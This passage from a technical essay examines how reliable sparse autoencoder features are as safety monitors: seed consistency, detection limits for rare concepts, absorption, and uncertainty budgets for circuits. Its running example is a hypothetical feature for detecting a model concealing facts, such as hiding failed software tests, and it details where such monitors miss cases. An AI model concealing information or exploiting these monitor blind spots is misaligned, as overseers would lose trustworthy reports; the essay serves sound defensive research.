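The average rate was about 0.75. This means an average second dictionary would match about 75% of the features, which can be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%.

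Part of the difference probably comes from the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of rule to the same dictionaries. In one set, trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of the features had a decoder match above 0.7, but fewer than 2% met the strict rule. The choice of rule alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 30% and 75%.

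The Llama dictionaries were also eight times wider than the GPT-2 ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less on Pythia. The Llama dictionaries reconstructed the output of an MLP, while the GPT-2 dictionaries reconstructed the running total that passes from layer to layer. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require applying both rules to both sets of dictionaries.

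| Study | Dictionary | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% of features |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 33,000 features | The same strict rule | 42% of features |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,000 features | The strict rule, across three seeds | Under 2% of features |
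| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 features | Any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% of features |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,000 features | Average cosine of one-to-one decoder pairs | 0.80 |

The last figure is an average similarity, not a share of features. If 60% of the pairs had a cosine similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of the features would pass the usual threshold.

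The results also conflict on which architecture is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more consistent at similar sparsity, where 0.3% of ReLU features almost never reappeared, compared with about 10% of TopK features. But in Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, TopK was among the most consistent designs and ReLU did worse. They had picked the settings that made each design most consistent, and their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active features that lowered the average.

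It therefore seems unwise to call either architecture more precise in general. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU was more stable but reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, while TopK reproduced 89%.

All these figures may overstate the overlap that a team starting from scratch would find. Paulo and Belrose trained all their dictionaries on the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so only the starting weights differed. Comparing published dictionaries can also be misleading. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind trained every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, which probably makes those dictionaries look more alike than independent ones would.

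### Which features come back

Individual features on GPT-2 varied widely around the average of 0.75. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by deleting them from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features activate less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction far more.

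Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", compared with 11% of those for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases, such as "no longer", or to groups of related words.

This is fairly reassuring for someone who studies how a model handles common concepts, but less so for someone looking for concealment, which is likely to be rare. Song and colleagues found that the rarest features in their TopK dictionaries, those active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. Frequency doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since Paulo and Belrose found many orphan features that were active more often than the shared ones.

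When a feature is missing from the second dictionary, that dictionary may still represent the same information in another way, as in the earlier example of two dictionaries for one plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case of this with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

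Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another dictionary's unstable features. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions worked about as well on a new dictionary as on its own. So the region of activation space that these features occupy is reproducible, even though the individual features are not.

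However, the region is too large to help much in finding a missing feature. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features effectively filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones.

Checking whether features reappear does make a useful blank test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across dictionaries, although their automatic explanations could still score well. Training a few more dictionaries could therefore reveal a difference between trained and random models that explanation scores can miss, as they did in Heap and colleagues' experiment.

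### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from October, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the large-data dictionary was:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
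|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By contrast, at 25 million tokens reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, and several other standard quality scores rose and fell with no clear trend. A developer who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving could therefore have a dictionary whose features were still changing.

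These percentages don't measure seed precision directly, because the two dictionaries in each comparison were trained on different amounts of data. They may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of features. If the starting weights were the same, agreement between independent seeds could be even lower.

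More data alone probably won't eliminate unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Remedies and their costs

Jedryszek and Crook tried one of the simplest remedies, a penalty on large weights. It adds a term to the loss:

λ′ (‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

where E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices and λ′ sets the strength of the penalty. In TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that met the strict rule from under 2% to about 35%.

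However, about 90% of the features die, meaning their weights shrink to nothing. At one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 shared features, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of reproducible features rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their results with an ordinary dictionary of that size.

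They also found that with the penalised dictionary, steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output, succeeded in 13% of attempts instead of 6%. The 13% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid explanation. If steering had failed for all of them, the success rate would have been 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained several dictionaries, merged their features, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two benchmark scores and slightly worse on two others.

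Pooling requires training several dictionaries to produce one, and the further training made some of the chosen features less reproducible again. A bigger worry for safety work is that pooling selects features that reappear across dictionaries. Rare features reappear less often, so a pooled dictionary could be more precise partly because it has dropped them.

Choi and colleagues removed the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all the activations in a single step, and they suspected that its errors push different training runs towards different dictionaries. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best activations for each input separately:

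minimise ½‖x − Da − c‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, with every aᵢ at least zero

It then keeps the selected features and recalculates their activations without the penalty, which removes the downward bias described earlier. Another term in the loss discourages features that are active together from having nearly the same direction.

ConSDL's matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84 across two image models and two small language models. This was 17.6% better than the average of six other designs, but only 1.9% better than the best of them. For activations, the gain over the best of the six was 13.3%. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL took roughly 8 to 10 times as long to train as TopK and about 20 times as long to produce readings, not counting the time to run the language model. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

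One of their experiments also shows how a consistency score can mislead. Without the term that keeps directions apart, the average cosine on Pythia rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but the dictionary contained about 3,200 near-duplicates. Duplicates can make matching easier without adding information, so a developer that reports a consistency score should also report how many distinct, live features its dictionary has.

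### Same feature or same conclusion

Some uses require a second dictionary to contain the same features as the first. A developer that has labelled thousands of features and wants to transfer the labels to a new dictionary needs to know which features correspond. So does a researcher who claims to have found the model's own unit for a concept. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but want researchers to measure consistency before using features to support causal claims or verify safety.

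Editing a model is more demanding than reusing a label. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the changes in the output:

output error = Σ ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a second change in the same direction as the first but half its size would barely pass. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used dictionaries with random directions.

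Two features needed more than similar directions to pass as a match. In one check, Li kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders, so matched features had a cosine of exactly 1 but activated at different times, and none of those pairs passed.

Li also found a cheaper test that looks only at what the two features add to the layer:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ measures how well the features' activations line up across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With the best r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so an error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 would fail even if the features' activations lined up perfectly. The low-compute test mispredicted the full test's result for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, so researchers could use it to screen features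 before they rely on an edit. Li has not tried it on language models.

For other uses, a second dictionary only needs to lead to the same conclusion. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained dictionaries on small networks that solve equations from physics. Only 1–2% of the features matched above 0.7 across dictionary seeds, but they report a stable result about where features act. Removing a feature that tracked a physical quantity, such as the height of a moving wave, tended to change the solution in a limited region, and the size of that region varied little.

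Patil and colleagues measured this stability across seeds of the physics network. It would be good news if it held across dictionaries, but they don't report whether a second dictionary for the same network leads to the same conclusion, which a safety team would need to know.

A developer could test this for the invented concealment feature by training a second dictionary with a different seed, choosing a concealment feature from it by the same labelling procedure, and comparing the conversations the two features flag. Suppose each feature catches 80 of the 100 real cases. If 78 of those are the same, the seed hardly matters. If only 64 are the same, as independent misses would give, the seed partly determines which cases reviewers see. The developer could then run both dictionaries and catch 96 cases, but might have up to twice as many innocent conversations to read.

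Disagreement between dictionaries can also help someone looking for hypotheses, because each new dictionary may suggest concepts that the others missed. A developer that keeps one dictionary for one version of its model can monitor conversations for months without worrying about whether another random seed would produce the same features, as long as it has tested that particular dictionary. Agreement between dictionaries matters again when the developer trains a new one for the next version.

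The release decision needs the most agreement between dictionaries because it relies on a feature not activating. If a second dictionary's concealment feature activates on the same tests, the first result may have been due to the random seed. A developer could train five dictionaries and report how many of their concealment features stayed inactive. Even if all five did, the dictionaries could all miss the same kind of concealment because they were trained on the same kind of text.

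## Detection limits for rare concepts and behaviours

If an athlete's urine tests negative for a banned drug, the athlete may not have taken it, or the sample may contain too little for the test to detect. Laboratories therefore measure the smallest amount a test can detect and report it with a negative result. A safety team faces the same ambiguity when a concealment feature stays inactive, even across five dictionaries.

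### Three limits and how to calculate them

Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain the standard method, which uses some samples with none of the substance and some with a little of it. The limit of blank is the highest reading to expect from a sample that contains none:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

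If the readings follow a bell curve, 95% of blanks fall below this limit and 5% give a false positive. The limit of detection adds a margin for the scatter of samples that contain a little of the substance:

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of low-level samples

About 5% of readings from a sample exactly at the limit of detection fall below the limit of blank and are false negatives. CLSI, the standards body that publishes the method, describes detection at this limit as "yes/no". To report how much of the substance is present, the laboratory needs the limit of quantitation, the lowest amount at which readings also meet its targets for bias and precision.

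Suppose urine samples containing none of a drug give an average reading of 1.0 nanogram per millilitre, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The limit of blank is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 2.0. If samples with a little of the drug have a standard deviation of 0.8, the limit of detection is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.8, or about 3.3.

The laboratory might also require the standard deviation to be at most 20% of the amount, the limit that *PrecivityAD2™ Blood Test* used for an assay of tau protein. At 3.3, a standard deviation of 0.8 is 24%, which is too high. At 5.0, a standard deviation of 0.9 would be 18%, so the laboratory could report amounts from 5.0 upwards if the bias there is also acceptable. From a reading of 4, it could report that the drug is present but could not give a reliable amount.

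An older shortcut was to measure only blanks and set the limit of detection two standard deviations above their mean. Armbruster and Pry quote the complaint that this "defines only the ability to measure nothing". Comparing a dictionary only with random baselines has the same weakness. It shows how high the scores go when there is nothing to find, but not whether a faint trace of the concept would score higher.

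The formulas need some adapting for a dictionary feature, because its activation is zero on most text and so doesn't follow a bell curve. A developer could instead take the feature's highest activation in each of 1,000 conversations without concealment, sort them from lowest to highest, and use the 950th as the limit of blank. The limit of quantitation has no full counterpart, because there are no reference conversations with a known amount of concealment.

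A dictionary needs separate detection limits for two kinds of failure. It may never learn a feature for concealment if the concept is too rare in its training text. Even if it does learn one, the concealment in a particular conversation may be too weak or too brief to activate the feature. A drug test can't fail in the first way, because chemists choose the drug before they build the test.

### How rare a concept can be in the training text

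A 2024 experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet showed the relation between frequency and dictionary size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that the model could list every London borough when asked, but a dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

In the same experiment, a dictionary had about an even chance of containing a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency was close to one divided by the number of live features. In the dictionary with 34 million features, only about 12 million were live, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features for an even chance of having a feature.

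In the invented chat example, the model conceals something in 100 out of a million conversations. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens, that is one occurrence in 10 million tokens, so the rule suggests a dictionary would need about ten million live features. Many dictionaries in published tests have between 16,000 and 131,000. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from single words, such as the names of cities and chemical elements, which researchers can count with a text search. A dictionary might also learn a feature for concealment from novels and news stories, where it is much more common, but that feature might not respond when the model itself conceals something.

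Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer an explanation. They treat training as a choice of how many dictionary features to spend on each pattern in the activations:

total loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often pattern i occurs, nᵢ is the number of features assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it occurs. If one feature is enough for each pattern, a dictionary with N features does best by covering the N most common patterns, so a bigger dictionary also covers rarer ones.

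Patterns that form a curve or surface can prevent a dictionary from learning rare concepts, because the dictionary can keep reducing its loss by dividing the curve or surface into ever smaller pieces. Suppose a curve occurs on 10% of tokens, and one more feature would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. That feature would reduce the average loss per token by 0.0001. A feature for a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 would reduce the average by only 0.00001, even if it removed a loss of 1 each time the concept occurred. Training would therefore favour another piece of the curve.

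In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a dictionary with 100 million features captured only 3 million patterns. They don't know whether real dictionaries behave this badly. When they trained small dictionaries on artificial curves and surfaces whose points varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra features levelled off early, which is mildly reassuring.

Rare features also take longer to learn. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ordinary gradient descent, the average correction to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would therefore take 10,000 times as long to learn as one active on one token in ten. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, partly compensates, but in the paper's idealised analysis the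 rarer feature would still take at least 100 times as long.

The BeFOND method rescales the corrections to remove the effect of frequency. It also infers activations in repeated steps, so a feature that accounts for part of the input reduces the activation of overlapping features. On SynthSAEBench, it detected the rarest quarter of the known features better than any other method tested.

### How rare the features in artificial tests are

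Those features are still fairly common, since the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench is active in one sample in 2,000. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) varies frequency and strength separately, so researchers can tell whether a dictionary misses features because they are rare or because they are weak. But its rare features are active in 2% of samples, far more often than a safety team should expect to see concealment.

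*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* included much rarer features, with frequencies ranging from one in 16 samples to about one in 300,000. Its dictionaries found mainly the common features in this range, although Matryoshka shifted slightly towards features of medium frequency and missed some of the most common ones.

Vafaii and colleagues also tested BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B. With about 524,000 features, it classified texts using a single feature with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best conventional design trained on the same amount of text. This modest improvement on ordinary concepts doesn't establish a detection limit for rare ones.

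O'Neill and colleagues changed the training text instead. They trained dictionaries on 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. The medical dictionaries reproduced about 15–20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and contained specialised features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. Automatic and human checks supported the feature labels.

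A safety team could do the same with conversations in which concealment is common. It would then have to check that the feature responds to concealment rather than to something else these conversations share, and that it still works on ordinary conversations.

### Absorption, which causes misses even for common concepts

A dictionary can also miss a very common concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with the first letters of words, because anyone can check the right answer. As a reference, they trained a linear classifier for each letter directly on the model's activations, then looked for the dictionary feature that best matched each classifier.

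One Gemma Scope feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as the main S feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of information about the letter.

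Chanin and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the "short" feature, which affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After they took the S component out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

They call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the other properties of "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The dictionary can represent the word in two ways:

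1 × s + 1 × t, with a total activation of 2

1 × (s + t), with a total activation of 1

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has half the penalty. If training forces every direction to have length 1, the second penalty rises to about 1.41, which is still lower than the first. So the dictionary learns a "short" feature that includes s, and an S feature that doesn't respond to "short".

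Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of a general feature. At a strength of 1, the general feature gave a reading of 1.00 alone but only 0.22 when a more specific feature was also present. When the general feature's strength was 0.75 and the specific feature was present, the reading was zero. A chemist would call this interference, since the same amount of a substance gives a different reading depending on what else is in the sample.

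To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues counted words that the classifier got right but every main feature for the letter missed, while one other feature with a component of that letter had by far the largest effect on the answer:

absorption rate = number of absorbed words / number of words the classifier got right

They found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. They think their figures are probably too low because the count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the information. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already moved the information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for dictionaries, avoids this limit by calculating each feature's contribution from its direction and activation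 instead of removing the feature.

*C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty to reduce absorption and reports absorption rates by letter. With the penalty, the rates for the rare letters Q, J and X were below 10%, comparable to or lower than those for the common letters C and S. Across all 26 letters, the rate rose slightly with letter frequency (rank correlation 0.40). Absorption therefore seems to be a different problem from rarity, and choosing a common concept doesn't avoid it.

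A more specific feature could replace the concealment feature in some situations. If the dictionary also learned a feature for "hiding failed software tests", the general feature might stay inactive on exactly those conversations, even when the concealment is obvious. A developer could look for a group of features that together cover the concept, as Chanin and colleagues did with separate features for capital and lowercase L. The developer should also train a simple classifier for comparison, since none of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched such classifiers at identifying first letters.

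### A spiking study for the concealment feature

Laboratories find detection limits by adding known amounts of a substance to samples that lack it. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* describes a typical study. The target was a molecule from the tuberculosis bacterium and its relatives. The researchers made 120 measurements on four pools of sputum without the target and 120 on four pools with a little of it added. They spread the measurements over several days, two batches of reagents and two machines so that the limits would account for the variation in normal use.

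The closest published equivalent for dictionaries is Klotz and colleagues' test with striped birds, which only compares images with and without an attribute and doesn't make the stripes gradually fainter. A developer could run a graded version for the concealment feature.

1. Collect innocent conversations as blanks. Include difficult ones, such as spy stories and polite refusals to share a password.
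2. Use half of the blanks to set the threshold, and the other half to measure false positives.
3. Write pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the model hides a fact, and vary the length of the passage in which it does so.
4. Have several people and models write them, on many topics, for the same reason that the tuberculosis researchers used two batches of reagents.
5. Run the feature on everything without changing the threshold, and plot the share it flags against the length of the passage.

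The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Length of the concealing passage | Conversations tested | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blanks) | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| 5 tokens | 300 | 66 | 22% |
| 20 tokens | 300 | 183 | 61% |
| 50 tokens | 300 | 264 | 88% |
| 100 tokens | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| 200 tokens | 300 | 288 | 96% |

If the developer wants to detect at least 95% of cases, the limit of detection is about 100 tokens. In the last two rows, doubling the length did not reduce the misses. If most of the 12 missed conversations at 200 tokens were about failed software tests, absorption would be a likely explanation. Length is only one measure of strength. A developer could also vary how important the hidden fact is or how directly the user asks for it.

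A separate study would need to measure how rare a concept can be before the dictionary fails to learn it. The developer could choose 100 topics that the model knows well, such as beekeeping, and remove them from the dictionary's training text. It would put 20 of them back at one token in 10,000, another 20 at one in 100,000, and so on down to one in 10 million, leaving the last 20 out as blanks. A single training run would test all the frequencies, and repeating it with other seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The developer would then plot the share of topics that have their own feature at each frequency.

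This would take a lot of training data, because a topic that makes up one token in 10 million would get only 50 tokens in a training set of 500 million. But a developer could do it once for each training procedure, and then have some idea of which concepts its dictionaries are too small to include.

### How much a run without misses proves

Suppose the feature had flagged all 300 conversations at some length. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the misses are independent, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

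(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate is probably below 1%. With no misses in 50, the number of positive samples that Cummings and colleagues mention for new diagnostic tests, it could be as high as about 6%. With 12 misses in 300, as at 100 tokens in the table, the observed miss rate is 4%, but the true rate could be slightly above 6%. The developer would therefore need more cases to be confident of detecting 95%.

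The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones that matter. If the 300 conversations were reworded from ten originals, they might contain little more information than ten cases, and adding more rewordings would not help. Finding no misses in ten cases is compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

### One real case in 10,000

In the earlier screening example, reviewers had to read about 126 flagged conversations to find one real case, because the feature also flagged 1% of innocent conversations. A more sensitive feature would hardly help. If it caught 90% of the 100 real cases in a million conversations instead of 80%, only 90 of its 10,089 alarms would be real, or about 0.9%. Catching every real case would raise this to just 1%, so the false-positive rate matters far more:

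| False-positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The first row uses the laboratory's usual limit of blank, which 5% of blanks exceed. That false-positive rate is far too high for screening conversations when real cases are this rare. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but raise the limit of detection, so the table's constant 90% detection rate is optimistic.

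By the rule of three, a developer would need 30,000 blanks (innocent conversations) with no alarms to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%. If the conversations came from real users, about three of the 30,000 would contain concealment, so somebody would have to read every conversation that raised an alarm to find out whether it was innocent.

A second check can be more practical than a stricter threshold. Suppose another language model reads the 10,089 flagged conversations and forwards 95% of the real cases and 2% of the innocent ones to human reviewers. The reviewers would then receive about 285 conversations, of which about 86 (30%) would be real. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same errors as the feature. If both flag spy stories as concealment, for example, the improvement will be smaller.

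### What an inactive feature supports

Suppose a developer runs 400 test conversations before release, and the reviewers who check the feature's alarms find no concealment. Even if the feature were a perfect detector, this result would show only that the model conceals something in fewer than about 0.75% of such conversations, by the rule of three. If the feature catches 90% of cases, the bound rises to about 0.83%, or 8,300 conversations in a million. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with this feature, the developer would need about 33,000 test conversations with no concealment found.

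The 90% also applies only to concealment as strong as the cases in the spiking study. The developer could say that it found no concealing passages of 100 tokens or more, rather than that the model concealed nothing. It could add that its tool would have flagged about 96% of passages like those in the study, and it should say that shorter passages would often have gone undetected.

If the dictionary has no feature for concealment, the result is not evidence about whether the model represents the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, knew the London boroughs for which its dictionary had no features. A dictionary may describe a rare concept by combining several broader features, or leave it in the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct, which attribution graphs put into error nodes. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that a large part of this reconstruction error can be predicted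 linearly from the activations, which suggests that it contains features the dictionary hasn't learned.

A developer can check for this by training a linear classifier on the model's original activations, using some of the spiked conversations, and testing it on the rest. If the classifier detects concealment that the dictionary misses, the activations contain the information and the dictionary failed to capture it. If the classifier fails too, the model may still represent concealment in another layer, or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

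## Uncertainty in circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit or an attribution graph combines many readings into one explanation of how a model reached its answer. Each reading can introduce error, and so can the method of combining them. Laboratories face the same problem when a result depends on several measurements, and they handle it with an uncertainty budget.

### How a laboratory draws up an uncertainty budget

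Most of the rules come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) accepts that some measurements are essentially computations, which leaves room for interpretability tools. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write the measurement model, a formula that gives the result from its inputs.
2. List the inputs, including any corrections.
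3. Estimate a standard uncertainty for each input, which is the standard deviation of the values it could reasonably have. This can come from repeated readings (a Type A evaluation) or from other information, such as a certificate (Type B).
4. Combine the standard uncertainties.
5. Multiply the total by a coverage factor and report an interval.

When the inputs are independent, the fourth step uses a root sum of squares, which JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out in full:

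u = √(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + …)

Here uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of an input, and cᵢ is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit.

Take the first glucose meter from earlier, which read 0.3 too high on the reference sample. The measurement model for a patient is

glucose = patient's reading − (average reading of the reference sample − certified value)

If the meter reads 6.3, the best estimate is 6.0. The standard uncertainties are 0.07 from the single reading, 0.03 from the average of five reference readings, and 0.10 from the certificate. The combined uncertainty is √(0.07² + 0.03² + 0.10²), or about 0.13. The laboratory reports 6.0 ± 0.25, using a coverage factor of 2, which gives roughly 95% confidence if the errors follow a bell curve.

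The budget also shows where more work would help. Averaging a hundred readings of the patient's blood would narrow the interval only to ± 0.21, because most of the uncertainty comes from the reference sample's certificate. A reference sample certified to within 0.02 would narrow it to ± 0.16 without extra readings.

### A budget for one importance score

Suppose a researcher finds that removing a certain feature lowers a model's probability of refusing a harmful request by 40 percentage points, averaged over a set of prompts. The researcher reports an importance score of 0.40. In this invented budget, the score has three sources of uncertainty:

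| Source | How the researcher estimates it | Standard uncertainty | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Draw many new sets from the original prompts, with replacement, and take the standard deviation of the scores | 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Choice of ablation | Set the feature to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt; the scores are 0.32, 0.40 and 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Dictionary seed | Repeat the test with the matching feature from several other dictionaries | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
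| Combined | Add the squares and take the square root | 0.11 | 0.0125 |

At a coverage factor of 2, the result is 0.40 ± 0.22, or between 0.18 and 0.62. The feature almost certainly matters, but the researcher couldn't safely say it matters more than another feature with a score of 0.30.

Using four times as many prompts would halve the first uncertainty but narrow the interval only to ± 0.20. The website Mechanistic Validity recommends splitting the variation by source for this reason. Adding prompts helps when the prompts cause most of the variation but does little when the seed does.

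Whether the ablation row belongs in the budget depends on the measurand. If the researcher defines importance as the effect of setting the feature to its average, the row no longer applies and the interval shrinks to ± 0.16. This is legitimate as long as the researcher makes no claim about how much the feature matters under other kinds of ablation.

In the seed row, some dictionaries will have no matching feature and therefore no score to include in the standard deviation. The 0.05 describes only the dictionaries with a matching feature, so the researcher should report separately how many had none.

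The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the prompts that happened to raise the score also made the choice of ablation matter more, the two errors could be correlated. In the worst case, the budget needs an extra term of 2 × 0.06 × 0.08, which widens the interval to ± 0.30. JCGM warns that ignoring such dependencies, or leaving out an important source of uncertainty, can lead to wrong decisions.

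### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured some of these sources in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used three simple tasks: working out who receives an object in a short story, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and completing a range of years with a later year.

When the causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small was calculated exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, a much faster method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

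Averaging over prompts removes part of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the average, using 100 independent prompts reduces the standard uncertainty to 5% of the average. But researchers building a circuit then keep or drop each connection depending on whether its average score passes a cut-off, so a small error in the score can change the circuit. For example, if the cut-off is 0.100, a connection that scores 0.102 with a standard uncertainty of 0.005 would fall below it in about a third of repetitions.

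Méloux and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which circuit and model disagree. The averages over models and tasks were:

| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| A new set of prompts for the same task | 0.79 | 0.30 |
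| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new prompts did. This may be because a resampled set leaves out more than a third of the original prompts on average and repeats others, so it has less variety. The low circuit error for paraphrases may be misleading, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which the circuits for one of the Llama models did badly.

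They then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. The table shows circuits for the task with years in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The numbers of shared connections follow from the sizes and overlaps they report.

| How the method scores and combines effects | Ablation | Connections | Shared with the first circuit | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients, sum over prompts | Average activation | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
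| Averaged gradients, sum over prompts | Activation from another input | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Averaged gradients, median over prompts | Activation from another input | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Averaged gradients, sum over prompts | Average activation at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, so the overlap of 0.57 is less worrying than it looks. The circuit with ten connections is more worrying because it shares only three with the first circuit, yet the two reproduce the model's answers almost equally well. A developer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

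For the story task, the overlap fell as low as 0.07, but those circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. Neither circuit explained the model well, so we learn less about the model from their low overlap.

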